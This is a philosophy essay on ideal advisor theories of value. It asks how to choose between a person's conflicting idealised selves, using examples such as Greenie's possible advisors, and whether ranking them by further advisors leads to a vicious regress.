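# Choosing among several idealised advisors: the regress of further advisors and the case of the religious believer

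## What an ideal advisor is and what it is meant to settle

Ideal advisor theories belong to metaethics, which asks what value is and what makes judgements about it correct. They hold that what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what an improved version of her would want for her. This advisor has her character and history but knows more, reasons without mistakes, or has calmed down and thought things over. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the approach by proposing that the better of two options is the one that people fully acquainted with both would prefer. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton later developed or endorsed versions of it. Since a person can be improved in more than one way, she may have several such advisors, and they may disagree.

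Bernard Williams gave the standard example of why we might look past what people want now in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams felt pulled both ways on whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. If the man drinks, his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain what he did, and he acted rationally relative to that belief. But it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol, and Williams concluded that he does not. On his account, a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The petrol case illustrates both conditions. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he is mistaken about what it holds. His wish for gin does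 not depend on that mistake, but this drink will not satisfy it.

Mistakes of this kind also keep people from wanting things that would be good for them. Sobel describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be bad for her. Another example is a person who has no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it if he did.

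Williams thought deliberation could do much more than correct false beliefs. A person can work out how to fit two aims together by taking them in order, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what would make for an entertaining evening. She can also picture an outcome vividly for the first time and find that she no longer wants it. All of this starts from motivations she already has, which for Williams included loyalties, emotional habits and long-term commitments as well as desires. He accepted the uncomfortable consequence that if someone has no interest in his own health, and neither true beliefs nor deliberation would give him one, then in Williams's sense he has no reason to take the medicine he needs. Williams added that we seldom know that anyone meets these conditions.

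### Railton's account of a person's good

The *actual self* is the person as she is now, with limited information and conflicting attitudes. An *idealisation* is a change to the actual self that is meant to improve her judgement, such as giving her full information or having her reflect calmly. The *ideal advisor* is the hypothetical person who results from an idealisation and tells the actual self what to do or want. The name comes from Rosati (1995), who used it for accounts of a person's good in the tradition from Sidgwick to Railton.

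Railton's version is the one that most of the later discussion takes as its model. As Loeb (1995) quotes it, a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of cognitive error and lapses of instrumental rationality (failures to take the means to one's own ends). Write A for the actual self and A+ for the same person so improved. The account then comes to this:

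*X is good for A if and only if, and because, A+ would want A to want X.*

The formula contains two wants, which belong to different versions of one person. On Railton's account, what matters is what A+ would want for someone in A's position, not what she wants for herself. Fully informed people have needs unlike ours, so copying their desires would often give silly results. For example, A+ already knows how every detective novel ends and may have no wish to read one, yet she may well want A, who does not know, to enjoy a few.

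The words "and because" make the formula a claim about why something is good for a person. Without them, it would mean only that value and informed desire go together. Someone who thought that value had nothing to do with desire could accept that, since perhaps a fully informed person wants what is good because she can see that it is good. Railton claims instead that it is good because she would want it. As Sobel puts the general point, theorists of this sort hold that desires ground what is good for a person and do not merely track it.

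Railton's account is a version of *idealising subjectivism*, the view that things are valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value them. Defenders of this view disagree about which attitude counts (wanting, approving, choosing) and about how to idealise the person. Brandt, for example, asked which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which he described as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Railton instead asks what an informed version of the person would want her uninformed self to want.

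Railton's account is subjectivist in the sense at issue because what A+ would want depends on A's psychology. Railton also calls himself a moral realist, and Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, explains that Railton takes a person's good to consist in natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. The two labels are compatible because A and everyone she knows can be quite wrong about what A+ would want.

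### The ideal observer and the rational agent

Railton's advisor resembles an earlier and more idealised figure, the ideal observer that Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth held that to call an act right, or to apply any other ethical term to it, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can imagine all of them vividly, and is disinterested and dispassionate. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's own remark that "any plausible description of an ideal observer will be a partial description of God." Ben-Moshe thinks Firth went too far, since it is unclear how we could know the reactions of such a being or why they should bind us. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people build up in imagination from their experience of judging others and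 being judged.

Firth's observer is impartial, whereas Railton's advisor, A+, has A's temperament and attachments and is asked only about A's situation. The observer is also the same for everyone. On Railton's account, something can be good for A but not for B without contradiction, because A+ and B+ are different people. On Firth's, two people who argue over whether an act is right disagree about the reactions of the same kind of observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on the ground that the disputants contradict each other, because the standard does not vary with the speaker.

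Some accounts of reasons for action also use idealised selves. The contemporary philosopher Michael Smith holds that a person has a reason to do something just when her ideally rational self would want her to do it. *Swimming Upstream*, a paper critical of the view, sets it out in those terms. Smith prefers this "advice model" to the "example model", on which a person has reason to do what she would herself be motivated to do if she were rational. Suppose a man with a violent temper has just lost an argument with his brother. If he were perfectly rational, he would be calm and would go round to make peace, so on the simple example model he has reason to do so. But he is not calm, and a sensible advisor who knew his temper would want him to stay at home tonight.

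Johnson (1997) defends the example model in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, arguing that it can accommodate cases of this kind. Johnson also argues that Smith's model, so far as it ties reasons to advice, breaks the link between a person's reasons and her own motivation, which made Williams's approach attractive. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the link survives because the advisor is so closely tied to the actual person's psychology that her advice can yield only reasons linked to that person's motivation. This dispute is about reasons, but a similar problem arises for anyone who relies on an advisor. The more idealisation makes the advisor differ from the person who asks, the less obvious it is why the advice should move that person.

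### Why the description may not contain the word "wise"

Suppose someone proposes that X is good for A if and only if, and because, a wise version of A would want A to want X. Being wise is, at least in part, judging well what is good, so the proposal amounts to saying that X is good for A because someone who judges well what is good for A would favour it. This does not explain what makes things good for A. Describing the advisor as "good", "virtuous" or "right-thinking" fails in the same way. According to Ben-Moshe, no theory of this kind can define the advisor's conditions in terms of getting the right results without being circular.

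So the theory needs a *descriptive specification*, a description of the advisor in non-evaluative terms. The usual example is "knows all the facts", but if these include facts about what is good, the account becomes circular again. This is why Firth's observer is omniscient only about non-ethical facts. A descriptive specification may mention the person's own values, since it is an ordinary psychological fact that she loves her sister or hates the army, but it may not mention which of her values are correct.

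Whether several familiar descriptions of the advisor are circular depends on how they are read. Brandt's "relevant information" is harmless if information counts as relevant whenever it would change the desire in question, but circular if it means information relevant to the person's good. "Fully rational" is harder, because views of how rationality relates to reasons have changed. Strandberg, looking back at Smith's work after thirty years, notes that Smith explained reasons in terms of rationality, while it has since become common to explain rationality in terms of responding to reasons. On the newer view, a fully rational advisor is roughly one who responds correctly to her reasons, so she can't be used to explain what reasons are. Zhuang raises a similar dilemma for Railton, arguing that the full-information analysis either has no normative force or is circular. If the description of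 the advisor contains no evaluative words, one may fairly ask why A should care what she would want, but if it does contain them, it assumes what it was meant to explain.

Some philosophers reject the restriction. Ben-Moshe cites John McDowell and David Wiggins, for whom value depends on the responses that are *warranted* under suitable conditions. "Warranted" is explicitly evaluative. Such a view may be true, and we may still learn something from it about how value and response are related, but it gives up on explaining value in non-evaluative terms, so an idealising subjectivist who wants that kind of explanation cannot adopt it.

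### Two kinds of authority

Ruth is the best judge of the time in her office. Her watch is accurate and she reads it carefully, so when she says it is a quarter past three, her colleagues have good reason to believe her. But her saying so doesn't make it a quarter past three, and when her watch's battery runs down she will be wrong, however confident she sounds. Ruth has *evidential authority*: her verdict is good evidence of an answer that is correct independently of her. The chair of a meeting, by contrast, has *constitutive authority* over whether it is over, because the rules let her close it by declaring it closed, whether or not she has any expertise.

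Idealising subjectivists give the ideal advisor constitutive authority. If A+ wants A to take the job abroad, that makes taking it good for A, and there is no further fact that A+ could have missed. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can consult the same A+ as evidence, because informed and clear-headed people tend to get such facts right. Ben-Moshe takes the constitutive view but says he does not claim to have ruled out the evidential one.

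The choice between an evidential and a constitutive advisor affects nearly everything else. An evidential advisor can be mistaken, so the reason for improving her is obvious. Each improvement makes a true answer more likely, as a fresh battery does for Ruth's watch. It is less obvious what the improvements are for if the advisor is constitutive, since one who meets the description cannot be mistaken. David Enoch's challenge to idealising as such starts from this difficulty. The ban on evaluative words also applies differently to the two, because "Ask the wisest person you know" is decent advice for someone looking for evidence and is empty only as an account of what makes the answer correct.

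A cannot learn from either kind of authority what A+ would say. Sobel mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised agent would want, and Rosati describes these accounts as providing a standard of our good even if we cannot use it to make our choices. The theory is about what would make a choice right and does not offer a method for choosing.

### What is good for me, what I have reason to do, what is morally right

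We also need to specify which question the advisor is answering, and theorists have put three to idealised people. A woman deciding whether to give a kidney to a stranger may ask whether giving it would be good for her, whether she has reason to give it, or whether it is morally right. The answers may differ, since the operation might well be bad for her even though she has excellent reason to go through with it.

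Applied literally, Railton's formula does not distinguish her good from her reasons. Her fully informed self might want her to donate out of concern for the stranger, and the formula would then count the donation as part of her own good, so it could not be a sacrifice. Rosati notes that such accounts need refining because not everything a person would want herself to want if fully informed is part of her well-being. Sobel agrees and adds that philosophers have found it hard to specify which of her informed desires do count. He regards a person's well-being as one significant source of her reasons among others.

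*Facts and values* (Railton 2003, first published in 1986) is expressly about non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people argue about which lives are good to lead, and it sets moral value aside. Loeb reports that Railton goes on to build an account of moral rightness out of this non-moral good, so he does not take the two to be the same. *Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) also allows that a rational agent may have no reason to obey a moral demand that still applies to him. Railton borrows David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave can grant that his attitude is unjust and ask "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding the word "unjust". An impartial observer of Firth's kind might condemn the knave, while the knave's own fully informed self, who shares his desires, might tell him to carry on.

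The observer and the advisor do not contradict each other in that case, because the observer judges what is right and the advisor judges what is good for the knave. A conflict between two advisors is a problem for idealising subjectivism only when both answer the same question about the same person. If both have constitutive authority, the conflict is worse than a disagreement between two good watches, because there is no independent fact, like the actual time, that either advisor could have got wrong.

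## How one person comes to have several ideal advisors

A person can have more than one ideal advisor because theorists describe the advisor in different ways. Even a single description can fit several versions of the same person, and these versions may give different advice.

### Different descriptions

Suppose Nora's brother asks her for a loan for the third time this year. A version of Nora who knew all the facts would know that he will gamble the money away, and would want her to refuse. A version who knew no more than Nora does, but was not angry with him, might want her to lend him half. A compassionate version might want her to give him everything he asks for. "Compassionate" can belong in a descriptive specification if it means "strongly moved by other people's suffering" rather than "moved as strongly as one should be".

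A theorist could try to merge the three into one advisor who is informed, calm and compassionate. These qualities may conflict, though, since vividly grasping the brother's misery could well upset the advisor's calm. The theorist would also have to say how compassionate the advisor is, because different degrees of compassion give different advisors, and "as compassionate as is appropriate" is an evaluative description.

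Theorists who care mainly about information face the same problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how the requirements accumulate. An advisor who knows about one option may also need to know about the alternatives. She must also be able to understand what she knows, have experienced the available lives, and be rational about means and ends. Each added requirement produces a different advisor, who may give different advice.

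Shemmer also objects that the advisor has to adjust her own desires to suit the actual self, but Railton gives her no standard for doing so. If she wants leisure for herself and hard work for the actual self, this may show only that she has a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the account circular, since benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being. Without some such requirement, two advisors who know exactly the same facts can disagree because they have different attitudes to the person they are advising.

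### Several ways to meet one description

J. David Velleman, quoted in Campbell's *Phenomenal Well-Being* (2006), pointed out that more than one advisor could fit the description "the person as she would be if she knew everything". Nobody is capable of knowing everything, so a person's psychology would have to be considerably altered for her to do so. Many different alterations would work, and the resulting people may want different things. A theorist can remove the indeterminacy by stipulating one alteration, but Campbell warns that the choice may be arbitrary, or made to get the answer the theorist wanted.

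The order in which the advisor learns things also matters. Campbell gives the example of ranking thirty-one flavours of ice cream in one sitting. A flavour will probably do worse straight after mint chocolate chip than after something made with lima beans. According to Campbell, Loeb (1995) objected in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that going through the same information repeatedly could leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent.

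Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, raised this difficulty for whole lives. He argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave her unable to live another without bias. Suppose the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination, which would shock her only in the first life that included it. She therefore doesn't learn what the later lives are like for someone who has lived no other. Five lives can be lived in 120 orders, and each order may leave her with different preferences.

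Sobel also considered an advisor who loses her memory before each new life and gets all her memories back at the end. This prevents earlier lives from affecting how she experiences later ones, but she must still judge them all from the outlook she has when the memories return. Suddenly remembering a life she lived with a very different outlook may tell her little about what it was like. Sobel added that the process might drive her mad.

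Even if she learned the facts in a fixed order, she might respond to them in different ways. Shemmer imagines that one fully informed version of a person undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Another fully informed version could not convert and still make no mistake.

### A life with too many voices

A person's outlook also changes as she ages, and a theorist has to decide which stage of her life to idealise. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices. Campbell's example is Susan, who is now fifty. We could give full information to Susan as she was at five, as she was at twenty, or as she is now, and we should not expect the same advice from all three. Idealising her at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, would still yield a different advisor for each way she might spend the many years she has left.

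*Against utilitarianism*, an online outline of Sobel's argument by the pseudonymous writer gwern, lists two replies. One is that some procedure could perhaps weigh the different judgements and produce a final one, though nobody has specified such a procedure. The other is that the fully informed Susans might all agree, whatever their ages. This needs an argument, because we have just seen that full information doesn't guarantee even one Susan a single set of preferences.

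Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a woman whose preferences depend on her choice: whether she marries or stays single, she will prefer the other life. Bykvist argues that letting each life be judged by the person who leads it, though it may seem fairer, threatens incoherence if a person's desires determine what is good for her while her preferences determine what is better. Suppose that if she married, she would like her life well enough but would prefer to be single, and that if she stayed single, she would dislike it. Judged by the desires she would have in each life, marriage is good for her and single life is bad, so marriage is better. But judged by the preferences she would have if married, single life is better.

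### Whether one advisor could take in every life

If one advisor could understand all of these lives and outlooks together, we might ask her and ignore the rest. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this standpoint the "birds-eye point of view" and argues that nobody could occupy it. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, illustrates the argument with a person who must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. It goes roughly as follows:

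1. To compare the two lives, the advisor must fully appreciate what each is like for the person who leads it.
2. A normal person can fully appreciate a life only if she already has the right sensibilities. The sympathetic life calls for sensibilities that the obtuse life would choke off.
3. The advisor would therefore need the sensibilities that suit both lives, although they conflict.
4. Someone who could take on either set as required would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own.
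5. But without a personality of her own, she has nothing on which to base a preference for one life over the other.

Choosing between two flavours of ice cream raises no such problem, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't turn us into people with different tastes.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also points out that the argument applies only to advisors who know everything about their options. A theorist could instead require an advisor who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, and Norlin suspects that Rosati might accept this. It would avoid the standpoint Rosati considers impossible, but I doubt it would leave a single advisor, since what a person can learn about a life probably depends on which sensibilities she develops first.

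Campbell replies that Rosati asks too much. He concedes that nobody could fully appreciate at the same moment a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But nobody can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at the same moment either, and we can still compare them. The advisor he proposes enters each life in turn, forgets everything else while she is there, and can go back as often as she likes to compare lives in pairs. Campbell expects all such advisors to reach roughly the same ranking.

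Campbell's advisors would agree, but because he has changed the question. They report which life felt most satisfying to the person living it, which he thinks even a lab rat might manage by pressing levers. He thinks the answer is a fact about the lives, which the advisors find out. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be that of a serial killer, and that her advisor might not want her to lead it. If we ask instead what the advisors *want* for her, as Railton does, we have no such reason to expect them to agree.

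Rosati also objects that even if an all-knowing advisor is possible, a person may see no reason to care what it wants. To understand how a blunt woman hurts her friends, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. The woman may lack that capacity and be no more moved by the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate must order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Rosati also complains that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting personal ideals as part of a person's motivation. This brings the advisor closer to what the woman cares about, but an advisor who gives priority to her ideals may disagree with one who gives priority to her everyday desires, so there is another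 choice to make.

### Greenie's advisors

Greenie, a character from the recent literature on idealising subjectivism, wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation, rich experiences and close relationships, and she strongly wants to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires about equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist on a remote island, a climate scientist in New York, or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. Someone who believes that values do not depend on desires could also agree that all of these are good lives for her.

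But Greenie might also thrive as an eco-terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations. She might find the planning absorbing, make close friends among her fellow bombers and have an overwhelming sense of purpose. A believer in independent values can object that there are reasons not to kill people or destroy their property, whatever Greenie wants. An idealising subjectivist has to base any objection on Greenie's own psychology. Pointing out that she doesn't want to bomb anything now isn't enough, because the man who had never tasted pineapple didn't want pineapple either.

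Perhaps a single advisor could contemplate all of these lives and find them equally attractive, in which case she would have no advice about which to choose. If Rosati is right that no such advisor is possible, Greenie has several advisors instead. The marine biologist and the conservationist would probably get along, but the conservationist is horrified by the eco-terrorist's violence, and the eco-terrorist despises the conservationist for living comfortably and achieving so little.

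We may doubt that full information would lead someone like Greenie to terrorism. It would include a vivid grasp of what bombs do to people, and most people who value close relationships would recoil from that. The case stipulates that she would not, so it shows only that someone could, in principle, be informed and consistent and still not recoil. For most of us, the disagreements would be milder.

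There may be even more advisors if idealisation can remove values as well as add them. For example, the banker might ruin her health but achieve so much for the environment that the loss seems worthwhile. If any consistent selection from Greenie's six values could serve as a starting point, there would be 63 starting points, from each value on its own to all six together. That seems too many, because dropping a value for no reason hardly improves judgement. But a theorist who wants idealisation to keep as many of Greenie's values as possible must explain why it should.

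One explanation is that Greenie's real advisor is the one most like her as she is now. This does not clearly single anyone out, because we could measure likeness by how many of her values survive, how strongly she holds them or how long she has held them. It also conflicts with the reason for idealising her, which was that her present outlook comes partly from ignorance and confusion. If the biologist and the eco-terrorist are both informed and free of error, it is hard to see why resembling the uninformed Greenie should give either of them more authority.

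### The contradiction

Suppose Greenie endorses two of her advisors as authorities on what is right. She then accepts the first two of these claims, and the third describes their disagreement:

1. An act is right if and only if the biologist favours it.
2. An act is right if and only if the eco-terrorist favours it.
3. The eco-terrorist favours bombing the power station, and the biologist does not.

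Together, 1 and 3 imply that the bombing is not right, while 2 and 3 imply that it is. Greenie cannot dismiss this as a rare exception, because 1 and 2 together entail that the biologist favours an act exactly when the eco-terrorist does. A single disagreement therefore shows that at least one of 1 and 2 is false. The same argument works if we replace "right" with "good for Greenie" or "what Greenie has most reason to do".

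If both advisors have constitutive authority, she must accept claims 1 and 2. Her position would be odd even if the advisors never disagreed, since she would be treating each advisor's favouring the act as the complete explanation of why it is right.

With evidential authority the contradiction disappears, because Greenie would believe only that each advisor's verdicts tend to be correct. Suppose she is wondering whether to sell her house to pay for a nature reserve, and at first thinks selling is as likely to be right as wrong. The biologist judges such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and the banker 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the biologist is in favour and the banker is against, one of them is mistaken, but Greenie can still learn from both. The odds that selling is right are 4 to 1 multiplied by 3 to 7, or 12 to 7, which is a probability of about 63 per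 cent.

This difference also limits a reply that gwern makes to Sobel in *Against utilitarianism*. Gwern argues that Sobel's objections succeed only if we require a judge who never errs. That is a good reply for evidential advisors, but it doesn't help with constitutive advisors, because we cannot attribute their disagreements to error.

Greenie could consistently give each advisor a different kind of authority. If the biologist's verdict makes an act right, the banker may still be a useful guide to what the biologist would say. But the banker then has no authority of her own and is wrong whenever the two disagree.

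### Ways out without a ranking

Greenie might divide the questions between her advisors, letting the biologist decide about her work and the banker about her money. The advisors cannot contradict each other if no act concerns both work and money. We often treat human experts this way, but important choices tend to involve several areas. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Resistance. His choice is difficult because an advisor on family matters and an advisor on politics would both have a claim to decide it.

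Greenie would also need a reason for drawing the boundary where she does. If she puts the banker in charge of money because the banker knows more about it, she is treating the banker's advice as evidence of an independently correct answer. If she draws the boundary for no reason, she could just as well have drawn it elsewhere and made different acts right. If she asked a further advisor to draw it, she would have to say why that advisor has the authority to do so. Dividing the questions suits Nora better. She might consult her calm self about quarrels and her informed self about loans. But each of Greenie's advisors has a plan for her whole life, and the parts of one plan may make little sense without the rest.

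Another way to avoid the contradiction is to relativise the verdicts. The bombing can be right relative to the eco-terrorist and not right relative to the biologist, just as a move can be legal in draughts and illegal in chess. Railton's account already relativises value to persons, which causes no trouble because each person has her own life to lead. But Greenie's two verdicts concern the same act by the same person, and she cannot both bomb the power station and leave it alone. Unlike a chess player, who knows which game she is playing, Greenie is asking which standard to use.

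She could know exactly what both advisors would say and still not know which to follow. In Bykvist's marriage case, waiting and adopting the standard of the person she becomes would not help either, because that person will prefer the life she did not choose.

Greenie might instead accept only what all of her advisors agree on. An act would then be right if and only if every advisor favours it, which is a single consistent standard. If "right" means *permitted*, neither bombing the power station nor leaving it alone is right, because at least one advisor opposes each, and Greenie does wrong whatever she does. It is more sensible to read "right" as *required*. Neither act is then required, so Greenie may do either, which avoids the contradiction but permits the bombing.

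We can also use unanimity to compare options, counting one as better than another only if every advisor prefers it. Suppose the biologist ranks research first, investing second and bombing last, while the eco-terrorist ranks bombing first, research second and investing last. They agree only that research is better than investing. If we add the banker, who prefers investing to research, they agree on nothing. Adding advisors can never increase agreement, so the many sources of new advisors are a serious problem for this proposal. The advisors would still all tell Greenie not to drink petrol, so unanimity would keep much of what made idealisation attractive. But it would give her little guidance on how to live, and one eccentric advisor could block a verdict that all the others accept.

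In a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, torekp argues that Sobel expects too much precision, since a theory of value may be as vague as value itself. A good definition of baldness should not call one head bald and another not bald when they differ by a few hairs, and an account of sentience is not defective if it gives no clear answer about insects. Likewise, if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend another, we may conclude that the two lives are incomparable. Shemmer, by contrast, requires any reading of Railton's account to give a determinate understanding of a person's well-being.

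Torekp seems right that a theory need not rank every pair of lives. If Greenie's advisors are split between marine biology and climate science, it is quite believable that neither life is better for her, and a theory that always ranked one life higher would be less plausible. But this defends requiring unanimity among the advisors, not endorsing each advisor separately, because claims 1 and 2 still contradict each other however vague "right" may be.

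The comparison with baldness is also less convincing when the advisors disagree sharply. We hesitate to call someone with thinning hair bald because the case is near a boundary, and a few more or fewer hairs would remove the doubt. Blowing up a power station does not look like a borderline case of a right act, since most people think it clearly wrong and the eco-terrorist thinks it clearly right. Torekp consults only the informed selves in the closest possible worlds, those that differ least from the actual one, and this might exclude the eco-terrorist. But this favours advisors who resemble the actual Greenie, and that preference needs its own defence.

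## Ranking the advisors by a further advisor, and the regress that follows

Greenie cannot treat each of her advisors as the final authority, but she might rank them and follow the highest. Idealising subjectivism requires the ranking to come from her own psychology, so some version of Greenie has to supply it. A *meta-advisor* is a further ideal advisor who ranks other ideal advisors.

### How the regress starts

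Greenie is still wondering whether to sell her house to pay for a nature reserve. The biologist is in favour and the banker is against. Suppose Greenie's meta-advisor is the person she would be if she were calm, and that this person ranks the banker first because she distrusts plans that are hard to reverse. Greenie can then replace her conflicting claims about rightness with a single one:

*An act is right if and only if the advisor whom Greenie's calm meta-advisor ranks highest favours it.*

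Selling the house is not right by this standard, and Greenie no longer accepts anything that implies it is. So ranking removes the contradiction, provided that the meta-advisor doesn't have two advisors tie for first place, but it does so by taking authority away from the biologist. The biologist now decides only the questions on which the banker has no view, and there may be none. It is doubtful whether Greenie still endorses both advisors in the sense she originally wanted.

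We might also want a meta-advisor to be compassionate. One who is strongly moved by animal suffering might rank the biologist first because of the animals the reserve would save. If Greenie endorses both the calm and the compassionate meta-advisor, selling the house is again both right and not right, and she needs a third-level advisor to choose between them. But perhaps she would prefer the calm one after a year of solitary thought and the compassionate one after a year of working in an animal hospital. She then has two third-level advisors who disagree, and needs an advisor at a fourth level.

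Choosing one candidate at any level settles the choices at all levels below it. If Greenie adopts the solitary thinker, the calm meta-advisor wins, so the banker wins and Greenie keeps the house. However many levels are added, she still has to choose at the top, unless the candidates there happen to agree.

### Justification, correctness and procedure

This regress could trouble Greenie in three ways. The first is as a regress of justification. She may want a reason to follow the calm meta-advisor's ranking. If her reason is that the solitary thinker recommends it, she needs a reason to trust the solitary thinker, and so on. Philosophers have discussed the general form of this regress since Sextus Empiricus, who asked how any belief could be justified if every reason for it needs a further reason.

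A different regress concerns what makes the ranking correct, whatever Greenie believes about it. Suppose the ranking is correct because the solitary thinker approves of it, and her approval counts only because someone at the fourth level approves of her. We then have to ask what makes the fourth-level advisor's approval count.

Greenie also has to do something about the house. If she has to choose an advisor before consulting one, but also has to consult one before choosing, she will never begin. A committee that insisted on voting on its voting rule before it held any votes would have the same problem.

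This regress of procedure is the easiest to escape. The chair of the committee can call for a show of hands, and Greenie can start with whichever advisor comes to mind. That settles whether the house is sold, but it doesn't make the decision right. Even if the regress could not be escaped, this would not refute idealising subjectivism, because the theory does not offer a method for choosing.

Whether the regress of correctness arises depends on the kind of authority the advisors have. If Ruth's colleagues doubt her watch, they can check it against a phone, then the phone against the station clock, and so on. They may never be fully justified in believing that it is a quarter past three, but the time does not depend on their checks. Greenie is in the same position if her advisors have only evidential authority. If they have constitutive authority, she also faces the regress of correctness,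 because there is no right answer about the house until something makes one of the rankings correct.

### When a regress is vicious

Some regresses are harmless. If snow is white, then it is true that snow is white, and it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever. This is not a problem, because each truth depends on the one before it, and the first depends only on snow. An endless series of advisors could be harmless in the same way if the calm meta-advisor already had authority for some other reason. Higher advisors could then approve of her, and of one another, without her authority depending on any of them.

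A regress is more worrying if each level gets its authority only from the next. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments*, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, the last person gave up the bag that Anne now has. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar that no one gave up. Likewise, if the banker borrows her authority from the calm meta-advisor, who borrows it from the solitary thinker, and so on without end, none of them has any authority of her own.

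Some philosophers think such chains are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Graham Priest, who imagines an endless row of objects in which each object is active if and only if the next one is. The objects could consistently all be active or all be inactive. If they are all active, we can explain why any particular object is active by pointing to the next, but we cannot explain why the whole row is active when it might not have been. Ricki Bliss concludes that a regress of this kind is benign if we want only to explain each member, but vicious if we want to know why anything has the property at all.

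Suppose Priest is right, and imagine two endless chains of Greenie's advisors. In one, the calm meta-advisor supports the banker, the solitary thinker supports the calm meta-advisor, and every later advisor also has a supporter. In the other, the advisors support the biologist in the same way. Everyone in the banker's chain could have authority and nobody in the biologist's, or the reverse. Both possibilities are consistent, and Greenie wanted to know which is true. So even if authority can pass down an endless chain, the chain won't settle whether she should sell the house.

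Peter Klein defends endless chains of reasons in another way. On his view, one belief can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other sufficiently probable. There must be a further reason for the first belief, but that is not what makes it a reason for the second. We could similarly claim that the calm meta-advisor has authority because she is calm and not because anyone approves of her, so her authority would not have to come from a further advisor. But Klein can appeal to the probability of truth, whereas an idealising subjectivist recognises no independent truth about value that calmness could help Greenie find. The subjectivist needs some other explanation of why calmness matters.

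### What could single out one idealisation

We could explain why one idealisation is the right one in three ways. It might be best whatever Greenie thinks of it. It might be the one she now endorses, in which case the uninformed and conflicted Greenie makes the final choice. Or it might be the one she would endorse if she were idealised. That last answer is circular until we say how to idealise her, and many idealisations would pass the test because each would produce a Greenie who endorses it.

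A standard that did not depend on Greenie's attitudes would be the most effective way to end the regress, since no further version of her would have to confirm it. Full information is the most promising candidate. One argument for it is that people without information fail to get what they already want, like the man who pours himself petrol. But idealising subjectivists usually expect an advisor to do more than help people get what they already want. Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no moral difference between the two cases. He can work out from information and logic that he has to give up one of these beliefs, but not which one, and another version of him might choose differently.

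A better argument for full information is that a person who has it has nothing left to learn. If there are no independent facts about value, then no further discovery could show that her preferences are mistaken, and what she prefers is up to her. This is a good reason to want an informed advisor, but it gives us no way to rank advisors who know the same things. The biologist and the banker both know all the facts, and we can suppose that the two meta-advisors do too. David Hume's followers hold that we can never work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If they are right, full information isn't enough, because an advisor who knows everything still has to decide what matters most to her.

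It is also unclear whether every way of acquiring information is an improvement. A novel might contain no falsehoods or bad arguments and still regularly turn generous readers into egoists. Greenie's advisor will think the novel opened her eyes if she reads it, but may regard it as a kind of brainwashing if she doesn't. We could try to distinguish brainwashing from persuasion by whether the method would have worked for any message, as it would for an orator who can convince a crowd of anything. But the novel may work only because of its content, in which case this test wouldn't count it as brainwashing. The test would also wrongly count some ordinary attachments as brainwashing. A woman who loves her home town would probably have loved another town just as much if she had grown up there, but few people would say she was brainwashed.

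Another worry is that an advisor who knew everything would be so unlike a human being that she might want things Greenie could not understand. The owner of a sick old dog does not decide whether to have it put down by asking what the dog would want if it knew all of physics. People, unlike dogs, do ask what they would think if they knew more, but they usually have modest changes in mind, such as reading a contract properly or meeting the people their decision will affect. A theorist who requires only modest changes has to say which ones, and so has to choose between advisors again.

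### Simplicity and closeness as tie-breakers

Suppose several fully informed advisors remain. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists tend to prefer the simpler one or the one that requires fewer changes to what they already believe. An idealising subjectivist might hope to break ties between advisors in the same way, without taking a position on what is valuable.

Scientists may prefer simple theories because simple theories are more often true, but the subjectivist cannot use that reason, since she denies that there is an independent truth about value. She could say instead that simplicity is good in itself, but then she relies on a value that Greenie may not share. Or she could say that simplicity, like consistency, is part of what it means to idealise someone. But then every ideal advisor already meets the requirement, so it cannot help her choose among them.

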